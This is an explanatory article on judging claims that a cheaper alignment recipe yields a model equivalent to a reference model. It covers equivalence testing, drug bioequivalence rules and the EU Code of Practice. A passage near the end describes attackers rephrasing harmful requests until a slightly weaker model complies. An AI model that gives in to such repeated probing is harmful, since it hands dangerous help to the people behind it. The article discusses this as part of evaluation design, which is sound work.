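# How to show that a cheaper alignment recipe produces a model equivalent to a reference model

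## What does it mean to say that a cheaper recipe matches a reference model?

A large language model is first trained to continue text. Alignment training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, gives useful answers and declines dangerous requests. The established methods are expensive because people have to compare many thousands of answers and developers have to run several large models side by side. Researchers therefore keep publishing cheaper methods, and they often recommend them by saying that the resulting model "matches" one trained the expensive way. The evidence is usually that the two models got about the same score on some test.

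A recipe is the whole procedure (data, algorithm and settings) that turns a starting model, the model before alignment training, into an aligned one. A training run executes a recipe once, with one random seed, and produces one model. A claim of parity compares a candidate model, which the cheaper recipe produced, with an established reference model.

### How developers align a model, and how they cut the cost

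Most recipes open with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People look at pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high rewards:

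$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model that SFT produced. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. (Papers call $\pi_0$ the "reference policy". It has nothing to do with the reference model in a claim of parity.)

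Each step offers something to save on. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the procedure but has a language model mark the better answer, which Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated to be more than ten times cheaper than paying people. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, which lets one write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Substituting that into the reward model's training loss leaves

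$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Training pushes the preferred answer up relative to the rejected one, and the whole thing runs, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, much like supervised learning.

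Distillation, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and quantization save money in other ways. In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Quantization stores a finished model's weights in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It involves no alignment training, but it raises the same question of equivalence because users get the compressed model instead of the full one.

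Developers compare the resulting models using benchmarks and judges. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that produces a percentage. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so a judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better of two answers, one from each model. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, and 50 percent means the two models are tied. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the methods for having a model label training data also work for having it grade finished models. This is convenient, but the labeler and the judge may then share the same preferences. The endpoint is the precisely defined quantity that the developer chooses to compare.

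### Three claims of parity

Lee and colleagues trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 model on either human labels or labels from a larger PaLM 2. They claimed that "RLAIF achieves comparable performance to RLHF" on three tasks. For summarization and helpful dialogue, human judges compared the two models' answers directly, and the AI-feedback model won 50 and 52 percent of the comparisons, or 47 and 50 percent after a correction for answer length. For harmless dialogue, raters marked each answer as harmless or not, and the AI-feedback model's answers were rated harmless 88 percent of the time, against 76 percent for the human-feedback model. "Comparable" therefore covered both a near tie and a 12-point gap in favor of AI feedback.

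The human evaluation used about 2,000 rating instances across all tasks and comparisons, each seen by three raters. A footnote defines "equally preferred" as a win rate not significantly different from 50 percent. That is a weak standard, since a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two models. Even if one head-to-head comparison had 700 of the instances, each counted as one vote, the 95 percent confidence interval around an even result would run from about 46 to 54 percent.

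Later surveys mostly repeated the claim. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI feedback as "comparable to or even superior to" human feedback. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is more careful. It says that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarization and dialogue, and that a key question is how the AI labeler's bias affects what the trained model learns.

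The evidence that DPO matches its reference is less clear. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and described DPO as "at least as effective" as the earlier methods, PPO among them. On summarization, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time, in a comparison for which the paper lists 272 respondents. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's win rate was 54 percent when the prompt included an instruction to value concision and 47 percent when it did not, so the winner depended on the prompt. On dialogue, the researchers had no working PPO reference. They could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the untuned base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a "rough proxy" for PPO.

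DPO and PPO start from the same objective, but this does not guarantee that they produce matching models. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. Suppose that there are three possible answers, that $\pi_0$ never gives the third, and that the preference data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, wherever the freed probability goes, so a model can minimize the loss while giving the third answer 90 percent of the time. PPO's penalty for leaving $\pi_0$ rules that model out. Real language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so this example is idealized, but in a small synthetic task in the same paper, DPO raised the probability of an answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

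They then ran the comparison on real data. On the dialogue dataset where the original study had lacked a PPO model, GPT-4 preferred PPO in 42 percent of cases, preferred DPO in 30 percent, and declared a tie in 28 percent. On a set of competitive programming problems, PPO solved 22.4 percent and DPO solved none. Their conclusion that PPO can surpass the other methods "in all cases" is slightly overstated, since in their own results for one model, an iterative version of DPO produced safe answers 100.0 percent of the time, compared with 98.6 percent for PPO.

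The settings in that study matter as much as which method won. PPO solved 18.0 percent of introductory coding problems with a small batch size and 44.4 percent with better settings, while the SFT model it started from solved 38.6 percent. DPO's safety rate rose from 55.4 to 95.8 percent after extra fine-tuning and some data filtering. "DPO" and "PPO" each name a large family of recipes, so comparing a well-tuned member of one with a badly tuned member of the other can make either method look better.

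Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, held more things fixed. They trained a DPO model and a PPO model from the same 13-billion-parameter starting model on each of five preference datasets, then scored all ten on 11 benchmarks. PPO was ahead by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points ahead on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 behind on truthfulness. The safety lead came from one dataset, made of votes from a public chatbot-comparison site. After training on it, PPO scored 79.4 on safety and DPO 67.3. With each of the other four datasets, the two safety scores were within a point of each other.

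*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests whether the reinforcement learning phase can be shortened "without significant degradation". It cuts the phase from 500 steps to 50 and raises the learning rate fivefold. Average accuracy fell from 57.0 to 55.6 on six mathematics benchmarks and from 59.9 to 59.2 on three others. The paper describes the short run as "only 1.4 points behind", but sets no threshold for what counts as small. Two of the six mathematics benchmarks come from the AIME, an American school competition, and have only 30 problems each, so the 1.4-point gap could be noise, or noise could be hiding a larger gap. The paper also treats leads and deficits differently. It puts the short run's 2.4-point lead over a rival method on the mathematics set in bold as an advantage, but calls the short run "competitive" on the other set, where it trails the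 same method by 3.3 points.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, makes the boldest claim, stating in its documentation that "LoRA performs equivalently to FullFT for reinforcement learning even with small ranks". FullFT is full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and the rank sets how many weights LoRA adds. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing this 2025 result, puts LoRA's compute at about 67 percent of that for full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, subtitled "An Illusion of Equivalence", examines the weights. It finds that LoRA leaves prominent new directions in the weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not, and that shrinking them restores some of what the model had lost from its original training, with little loss of performance on the new task. Both groups use the word "equivalent", but their findings do not contradict each other, because Thinking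 Machines is describing scores on the trained task and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* is describing what else changed in the model.

### Five things that "equivalent" can mean

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. That is its output distribution, and the strictest meanings of equivalence apply to it directly. From strongest to weakest:

1. Identical output distributions. For every prompt, both models give each possible answer with the same probability. Nobody could tell them apart, however many answers they collected.
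2. Distributions within a stated distance. The developer names a way of measuring the gap between two distributions and a limit that it must not exceed. With total variation distance, for example, a limit of 0.01 means that no kind of answer is more than one percentage point likelier from one model than from the other.
3. The same verdict on each prompt. The wording may differ, but the judge or the answer key rules the same way on both models every time. A prompt on which the verdicts differ is a flip.
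4. Averages within a margin. The two models' scores on an endpoint differ by less than the margin, the largest difference that the developer accepts as unimportant, fixed before seeing the data. Statisticians call this equivalence, and the standard test for it is a pair of one-sided tests (TOST).
5. No worse than the reference by the margin. The candidate may be better by any amount. This is non-inferiority.

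A toy example pulls them apart. Take ten harmful requests and a reference model that always refuses requests 1 to 8 and always complies with 9 and 10. Its refusal rate is 80 percent. Set the margin at 5 points and the distance limit at 0.01, treat the ten requests as all that matter, and let the verdict on a request be what the model usually does. Here are four candidates:

| Candidate | Refusal rate | No worse by the margin | Average within the margin | Same verdicts | Within the distance | Identical |
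|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses all ten | 100% | yes | no | no | no | no |
| B refuses 3 to 10, complies with 1 and 2 | 80% | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| C refuses 1 to 8, always in different words | 80% | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| D copies the reference, but complies with 1 to 8 once in a hundred tries | 79.2% | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Candidate B has exactly the same score as the reference but behaves differently on four requests out of ten. If requests 1 and 2 are about nerve agents and 9 and 10 are about picking locks, the equal scores are not reassuring. Candidate D is almost the same model as the reference, but it would still answer about ten thousand of every million requests that the reference always refuses.

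Cases like candidate B occur in practice. On one of Ivison and colleagues' datasets, the DPO and PPO models averaged 58.4 and 58.7, but DPO was 8 points ahead on truthfulness and PPO was more than 6 points ahead on coding. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that, of two teacher models with comparable accuracy, the one trained to keep its answers short produced a weaker student.

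The ranking is not quite strict in the middle, because two models with very close distributions can still differ in their usual verdict on a prompt. If the reference refuses a request 50.4 percent of the time, a drop of one percentage point is enough to flip its usual verdict. Models also normally sample their answers at random, so even a model compared with itself will give different verdicts on some prompts if each is tried only once.

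The published claims are hard to place on this list. "At least as effective" sounds like non-inferiority, and "comparable" and "equivalently" sound like averages within a margin, but none of these claims came with a margin, so no result would have counted against them.

### Where the claim has legal weight

Developers have a reason to claim parity besides lower training costs. If the candidate is equivalent to the reference, the safety tests done on the reference arguably cover the candidate too and don't need to be repeated. European rules already allow a version of this argument.

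The European Commission describes the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", which includes help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter may also indicate what the rest of the world will come to expect.

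In the chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, define a "similarly safe or safer model", one risk at a time. The developer first needs a safe reference model. That model must either have been through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out. The developer must also know it well enough, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

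- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could come about.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in such things as architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it is higher.

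If a model qualifies, its developer can skip the outside evaluations that the Code otherwise requires. The developer also does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the developer can also skip the regular six-month updates to that report. The developer still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office, and if the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

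The benchmark condition is a form of non-inferiority in which lower scores are better, because the scores measure dangerous capabilities. It suits a cheaper alignment recipe poorly, since such a recipe may well leave the model's knowledge of chemistry unchanged but alter how readily the model shares it. Tendencies and safeguards fall under the condition about known differences, which a developer who has tested very little will find easy to meet. The Code tells developers to allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but it gives no number for that margin or for the "negligible" one, so each developer has to decide how large a difference it may ignore.

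## How do drug regulators show that one product can replace another?

Two products can contain the same amount of the same drug and still act differently. A history compiled by BEBAC, a consultancy that specializes in drug comparisons, describes patients who were poisoned by the epilepsy drug phenytoin after the manufacturer replaced an inactive filler, calcium sulfate, with lactose. After a series of such cases, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began asking for direct comparisons between products. The test it adopted in 1972 had the same flaw as many current claims about language models.

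The FDA's test looked for a significant difference between the products. A significance test assumes no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data would then be very surprising. Otherwise, the products may be alike, or the study may have been too small to tell. A non-significant result is therefore only an absence of evidence for a difference, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, found that large projects that repeat published experiments had mistaken such results for evidence of no difference. Some of these projects counted two non-significant results in a row as a successful replication, which a researcher can "virtually always" achieve with small enough samples. Lee and colleagues' definition of "equally preferred" rests on the same mistake.

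The FDA knew about the problem and added a requirement that the study have an estimated 80 percent chance (its power) of detecting a 20 percent difference. Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the FDA, showed in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* that this safeguard did not work. In an example of a small study with a margin of 20 units, products with a measured difference of 10 units passed as equivalent when the standard error was 6. They failed when it was 2, because the greater precision made the same difference statistically significant. The chance of wrongly passing a product on the edge of the margin peaked at 6.0 percent in a study of 12 people and 9.6 percent in one of about 40, above the 5 percent that many users assumed.

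### Reversing the hypotheses

Schuirmann's preferred method puts the burden of proof on whoever claims equivalence. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the two products and $\Delta$ the margin. The null hypothesis, which stands until the data overturn it, is now that the products are not equivalent:

$$H_0:\ \delta \le -\Delta \ \text{ or } \ \delta \ge \Delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1:\ -\Delta < \delta < \Delta$$

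The null hypothesis has two halves, so the researcher runs two one-sided tests (TOST). One tries to reject "worse by at least the margin" and the other "better by at least the margin". If $d$ is the observed difference and $SE$ its standard error, the tests succeed when

$$\frac{d+\Delta}{SE} \ge z_{1-\alpha} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\Delta-d}{SE} \ge z_{1-\alpha}$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for the usual error rate $\alpha$ of 5 percent (small studies use a slightly larger number). The researcher may conclude equivalence only if both succeed. In Schuirmann's example this reverses both verdicts: the imprecise study fails and the precise one passes.

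Two tests at 5 percent each might seem to add up to a 10 percent risk of error, and statisticians do usually tighten the threshold when they run several tests. Here they don't need to. Suppose that the products are not equivalent because the new one is worse by at least the margin. To pass it, the researcher has to reject "worse by at least the margin", which is true, and the first test does that with probability at most $\alpha$. Requiring the second test to succeed as well can only make the mistake rarer:

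$$P(\text{both tests succeed}) \le P(\text{first test succeeds}) \le \alpha$$

If the new product is instead better by at least the margin, the same argument applies to the second test. The two cases cannot both be true, so the error rates of the two tests are not added together. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a one-line version of this proof for a setting where a model replaces human respondents.

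The proof also applies to multiple endpoints. If a developer requires the candidate to pass on all of ten endpoints, the chance of wrongly passing a model that truly fails on any of them is still at most $\alpha$. However, this requirement reduces power. A candidate with a 90 percent chance of passing on each of ten independent endpoints will pass on all ten only 35 percent of the time.

The two inequalities hold when $d - 1.645\,SE$ is no lower than $-\Delta$ and $d + 1.645\,SE$ is no higher than $\Delta$. Those two numbers are the ends of the 90 percent confidence interval, so the researcher can simply compute that interval and check whether all of it lies within the margin. The level is 90 percent because there is a 5 percent risk of error at each end.

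Failing this check does not show that the products differ, and a larger study might still show that they are equivalent. Schuirmann also wrote that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study" and that it should have no chance of passing. A rival method could pass such a study because it subtracted one test's p-value from the other's. P-values of 0.44 and 0.40, neither close to significant, gave a combined 0.04 and a finding of equivalence.

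### A win rate of 48 percent

Suppose a developer compares a candidate model with its reference on open-ended prompts and sets a margin of 5 points, so that any true win rate between 45 and 55 percent counts as equivalent. Each comparison is one independent vote, with no ties. The standard error of an observed win rate $w$ is then $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Here is what a win rate of 48 percent would mean in a small study and a large one:

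| Comparisons | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41.1 to 54.9% | 42.2 to 53.8% | no | no |
| 3,000 | 46.2 to 49.8% | 46.5 to 49.5% | yes | yes |

With 200 comparisons, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference", although the candidate's true win rate might well be 43 percent. With 3,000, the developer would find that the candidate is almost certainly worse than the reference, but by an amount they agreed in advance to ignore. A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compared each model's scores in the two languages with a margin of 10 points. All 12 models passed. Four also had a statistically significant gap between the languages on a matched subset of puzzles, but none of those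 gaps exceeded 4.8 points.

How many comparisons would be enough? If the two models are truly tied, the probability of passing is approximately

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{SE} - 1.645\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution (a negative result means no chance). For this to reach 90 percent, the margin has to be 3.29 standard errors wide. Near an even win rate the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so $n = (3.29 \times 0.5/\Delta)^2$. Halving the margin quadruples the work.

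| Margin | Fewest comparisons that could ever pass | For 90% power if the models are tied | For 90% power if the true win rate is 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 270 | 1,080 | 1,350 |
| 2 points | 1,700 | 6,800 | 21,400 |
| 1 point | 6,800 | 27,000 | impossible |

By this count, the 200-comparison study was too small to show equivalence, since even an observed win rate of exactly 50 percent would have given an interval from 44.2 to 55.8. The last column matters more in practice because a cheaper recipe is unlikely to produce an exact tie. With a 1-point margin, a true win rate of 49 percent is on the boundary, so no amount of data will reliably show equivalence.

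Benchmarks with an answer key can give a more precise comparison because both models answer the same questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their scores, so the noise comes only from flips, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models flip on a share $f$ of $n$ questions and score about the same overall, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{f/n}$, and 90 percent power for a margin $\Delta$ requires about $10.8\,f/\Delta^2$ questions. At a flip rate of 10 percent, that is about 430 questions for a 5-point margin and 10,800 for a 1-point margin. The AIME benchmarks have only 30 problems each. If two models flip on a fifth of them, even equal scores are compatible with a true gap of about 13 points.

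Some AI researchers have started using this procedure. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether different ways of obtaining a model's confidence in its answers agree. It measured the quality of that confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, and set a margin of 0.015 in advance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all three comparisons were inconclusive. One had an interval that excluded zero, so there was a detectable difference, but the data did not show whether it was small enough to ignore. Researchers often use GPQA Diamond to rank models, but its 198 questions were too few for this margin.

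*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used more data (635 paired items) and a margin of 5 points. GPT-5.3-chat with some added processing steps passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. It would have passed against Claude Opus 4.6 only with a margin of 7 points, so the paper describes that result as "near-parity". Reporting the smallest margin that would have passed is good practice because it lets readers who prefer a different margin judge for themselves, but the developer should not adopt that margin afterwards. Each system answered each item only once, so the intervals don't account for random variation in a model's answers to the same item.

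### Average bioequivalence

In the United States, the maker of a generic drug has to show that it is bioequivalent to an approved product. The law defines this in terms of the rate and extent of absorption, which must "not show a significant difference" from those of the original. Read literally, that wording invites the old mistake, but the FDA applies it with the reversed hypotheses. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), final since May, replaced guidance from 2001. The draft version, the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), recommended TOST and the 90 percent interval. When the FDA (2026) announced the final text, it listed changes on matters such as sample size and outliers, but none to the basic test. A companion document that became final at the same time, the FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints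 for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), describes the standard study:

1. The applicant recruits healthy adults, at least 12 of whom must yield usable data. Healthy people vary less than patients do, which makes a difference between the products easier to see.
2. Each volunteer takes a single dose of both products, in random order. This is a crossover design. Between the doses comes a washout period, typically more than five times as long as the body takes to eliminate half of the drug.
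3. Staff draw 12 to 18 blood samples per dose and plot the drug's concentration over time. The area under the curve (AUC) measures total exposure, and the highest point (Cmax) measures the peak.
4. The statistician takes logarithms and estimates the ratio of the new product's average to the reference's, with a 90 percent confidence interval.
5. The product passes if the interval lies between 80.00 and 125.00 percent, for total exposure and for the peak.

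The logarithms are there for a reason. Total exposure follows a simple equation,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{F \times D}{CL}$$

where $D$ is the dose, $F$ the fraction of it that the body absorbs and $CL$ the rate at which this particular person clears the drug. People differ widely in clearance. But each volunteer takes the same dose of both products, so on the log scale dose and clearance cancel:

$$\ln \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{new}} - \ln \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ref}} = \ln F_{\text{new}} - \ln F_{\text{ref}}$$

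This leaves the one thing that the manufacturer could have changed. The limits of 0.80 and 1.25 also form a symmetric margin on the logarithmic scale, where they become −0.223 and +0.223.

BEBAC's history includes measurements from a crossover study of 12 people that failed under the 1972 rule, because its estimated power was only 46 percent, but passes under the current method. The ratio is 103 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 87 to 122. The whole interval has to fit between 80 and 125, so those limits do not mean, as people sometimes think, that a generic may deliver 20 percent less of the drug. With that much scatter in so small a group, the observed ratio had to be between about 94 and 106 percent to pass. The individual ratios ranged from 75 to 177 percent. Some of that is ordinary day-to-day variation, but the method does not establish whether the products match in each person,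 which is why it is called average bioequivalence.

Bioequivalence studies usually have fewer than 60 people (Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud, 2014, *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies*). That is enough because the margin is wide, each person serves as their own control, and a blood level carries far more information than a choice between two answers. A benchmark that gives two models the same questions is also a crossover study, but it needs no washout period because each question can be run in a fresh context.

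The FDA also limits what applicants can leave out. They may not drop a volunteer's data just because the values look unusual, and they must submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including pilot studies and failed ones. No comparable rule prevents a developer from comparing two language models on 20 benchmarks and publishing only the 12 on which they scored about the same.

### Three routes and what each takes for granted

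A bioequivalence study measures drug levels in the blood of people who are not ill, and does not test whether the generic cures patients. This works only if similar levels in the blood lead to similar levels where the drug acts, and those lead to similar effects in patients. That is a reasonable assumption for a known molecule, and the original manufacturer's trials have already shown its effects.

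The assumption doesn't hold for every generic. The amount of a skin cream that reaches the blood is a poor guide to how well it works on the skin. For some products of this kind, the FDA's 2022 draft recommended a trial in which patients receive the generic, the original or a placebo. When the outcome is success or failure, the 90 percent interval for the difference in success rates between the generic and the original has to lie within the limits, and both products have to beat the placebo. So even when the active ingredient is the same, a manufacturer may have to run a trial in patients if the simpler measurement doesn't show how well the product works.

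A biosimilar is a second manufacturer's copy of a biological medicine, such as an antibody, that living cells produce. Because the second manufacturer uses its own cells and process, its molecules are never exactly the same as the original's. It therefore has to compare the two products' molecules in the laboratory, then their behavior in the body, and traditionally also their effects in a trial with patients. European regulators now ask for this trial less often, under a paper described in GaBI Online's *EMA adopts landmark reflection paper on tailored clinical approach for biosimilars* (2026). The manufacturer assumes that the laboratory tests would detect any difference that matters.

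If a new drug shares only its purpose with the established one, comparing blood levels of the two molecules isn't useful. The developer has to measure what happens to patients instead, often in a non-inferiority trial. The main European document is *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, an October 2025 draft from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Consultation ended on May 31, 2026, and the EMA still listed the guideline as a draft in August.

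The guideline distinguishes two aims of non-inferiority trials. The first is to show absolute efficacy, meaning that the new drug is better than nothing. If giving patients a placebo would be unethical, the developer compares the new drug with one that works, and the new drug can succeed even if it is clearly weaker than that comparator. The second aim is to show relative efficacy, meaning that the new drug is not worse than the comparator by more than a clinically acceptable amount. A claim that one model "matches" another is a claim about relative efficacy. A cheaper recipe that clearly improves on the starting model but trails the reference has only absolute efficacy.

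In either case the developer assumes that the comparator worked as well in this trial as it did in earlier ones. If neither drug worked, they would still look alike. Adding a placebo group solves this problem, and the EMA calls that design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. Developers of language models can always use the starting model as the placebo group, because having it answer test prompts harms nobody.

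For equivalence in clinical trials, the EMA also requires the 95 percent interval, rather than the 90 percent interval, to lie within the margin. This lowers the risk of wrongly passing a drug from 5 to 2.5 percent. The guideline does not cover bioequivalence studies. For a win rate with a 5-point margin, the stricter standard would raise the number of comparisons needed for 90 percent power from about 1,080 to 1,300. It can also change the conclusion in a close case. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports equivalence between a model with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini, based on raters' scores of their output on a 5-point scale. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, inside the margin of 0.25, but the 95 percent interval would end at about 0.251, just outside it.

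### Which route fits a cheaper model?

| Route | What the two products share | What the maker measures | Closest case among language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | the active molecule | blood levels in healthy people | a quantized copy |
| Biosimilar | the product that both makers aim at | molecular structure, blood levels, sometimes effects in patients | a distilled model |
| New drug | the purpose | effects in patients | a different training algorithm |

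A quantized copy is the best candidate for the generic route, but an imperfect one. It has the same architecture as the original and, apart from rounding, the same weights. A generic tablet, however, contains exactly the same molecule as the original, and the manufacturer changes only what surrounds it. Rounding changes the weights, which are the model's equivalent of the active ingredient. A drug maker who altered every molecule slightly could not use the generic route.

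Distillation is like making a biosimilar, because the developer tries to reproduce a known product by another process. The developer can query the reference model as often as the budget allows. But the student model is trained on the reference's answers to only a particular set of prompts, and its behavior on other prompts depends on its own earlier training. Biosimilar makers can examine a protein's structure and have a good idea which features matter. A model developer can read every weight in both models, but for most behaviors nobody knows which weights to compare.

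Replacing PPO with DPO, or human labels with AI labels, is like replacing a drug with a new one that contains a different molecule. The two recipes may share a starting model, a dataset and, on paper, an objective, but Xu and colleagues showed with a counterexample that DPO can still produce a model that PPO would not. The developer therefore has to measure the behaviors that people care about, one endpoint at a time, as in a clinical trial. LoRA needs the same testing, because matching scores on the trained task do not rule out changes elsewhere.

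### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Most published claims of parity concern new recipes, which should need the strongest evidence, yet developers usually support these claims with the kind of evidence that suits a generic, such as similar results on one or two inexpensive measurements. The EU Code's light-weight benchmarks have the same problem. Blood levels can replace a clinical trial because the equation for total exposure isolates what the manufacturer changed, and because decades of pharmacology connect the level of a known molecule to its effects. No such equation connects a benchmark score to how a model will respond to a suicidal user or a request for malware. Ivison and colleagues' models had nearly equal averages, but one was better at coding and the other at truthfulness, so a single score is weak evidence that two models are equivalent.

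A language model's outputs are roughly comparable to the bloodstream, because a model affects its users only through its outputs. But a drug has one concentration curve per person and dose, while a model has a separate output distribution for every prompt, and there are more possible prompts than anyone could test. Two models can therefore agree closely on the prompts in a study and still differ on prompts that weren't tested.

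Users also choose those prompts, and some look for ones that make the model fail, whereas patients do not search for the meal or time of day at which a generic stops working. Suppose the reference always refuses a certain harmful request, while the candidate complies with one in every thousand phrasings of it. On a random sample of phrasings, the refusal rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, well within any margin in this section. Someone who tries a thousand random phrasings has a 63 percent chance of getting the answer from the candidate and no chance with the reference. Attackers who learn from each refusal will need fewer attempts.

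Drug regulators sometimes call for direct tests of misuse rather than relying on average results under normal use. Some slow-release tablets can release their drug too quickly in alcohol, so the FDA recommends testing certain products in alcohol before approval. Its statistical guidance also covers laboratory comparisons of abuse-deterrent products, which are designed to be hard to crush or dissolve. Model developers can likewise include attacks among their endpoints, but there are fairly few ways to tamper with a tablet, while people keep inventing new ways to attack a language model.

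## How large a difference may be ignored?

The choice of margin can determine the result of a comparison before anyone runs a model. A win rate of 48 percent in 3,000 comparisons counts as equivalent if the margin is 5 points, but not if it is 3. The two one-sided tests don't determine what the margin should be, and the EU's Code lets the developer choose it. Drug regulators have had to be more specific, because a company that may pick any margin can get almost any drug approved.

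### The effect to keep and the loss to accept

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) defines two limits, M1 and M2. M1 is the full effect, compared with no treatment, that researchers can assume the reference drug has. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that is acceptable in practice, and it cannot be larger than M1. A new drug that falls short of the reference by less than M1 is still better than no treatment, but it must fall short by less than M2 to replace the reference.

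The EMA's draft guideline gives an example with numbers. Suppose that earlier trials compared the reference with a placebo and found a 95 percent confidence interval for its effect of 10 to 16 points. The true effect might be as low as 10, so M1 is 10. If the company sets a margin of 4, the new drug keeps at least

$$\frac{10-4}{10} = 60\%$$

of the effect. If the true effect is 16, it keeps 75 percent. The EMA wants the margin to be smaller than M1 as a precaution, because the reference may not work as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. If its effect has slipped to 7 points, a drug that is 4 points worse still does some good.

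The same arithmetic can give a surprisingly wide margin for a language model. Suppose the starting model answers 40 percent of a set of prompts acceptably, the reference answers 90 percent, and the developer's measurements put this 50-point effect between 48 and 52. M1 is then 48 points. Keeping 60 percent of it allows a margin of 19.2 points, so a candidate that answers only 71 percent of the prompts acceptably could be within the margin. Its users would get a bad answer 29 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. A developer who wanted bad answers to rise by no more than a tenth, from 10 percent to 11, would need a margin of 1 point, which keeps 98 percent of the effect.

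The EMA warns against this use of the preserved fraction. Evidence that a drug keeps 60 percent of the reference drug's effect helps to show that it beats a placebo, but does not show that losing the other 40 percent is acceptable for patients. A fixed fraction also permits a larger loss when the reference drug has a larger effect.

M1 is more useful when alignment training has a small effect. In Xu and colleagues' coding experiment, a model trained using PPO with good settings solved 44.4 percent of introductory problems, and the SFT model it started from solved 38.6 percent. With a margin of 5 points, a recipe that kept only 0.8 of those 5.8 points would be accepted. With a margin of 6, a recipe that did nothing would be too. A developer should therefore run the starting model on every endpoint and reject any margin that would let the starting model count as a match.

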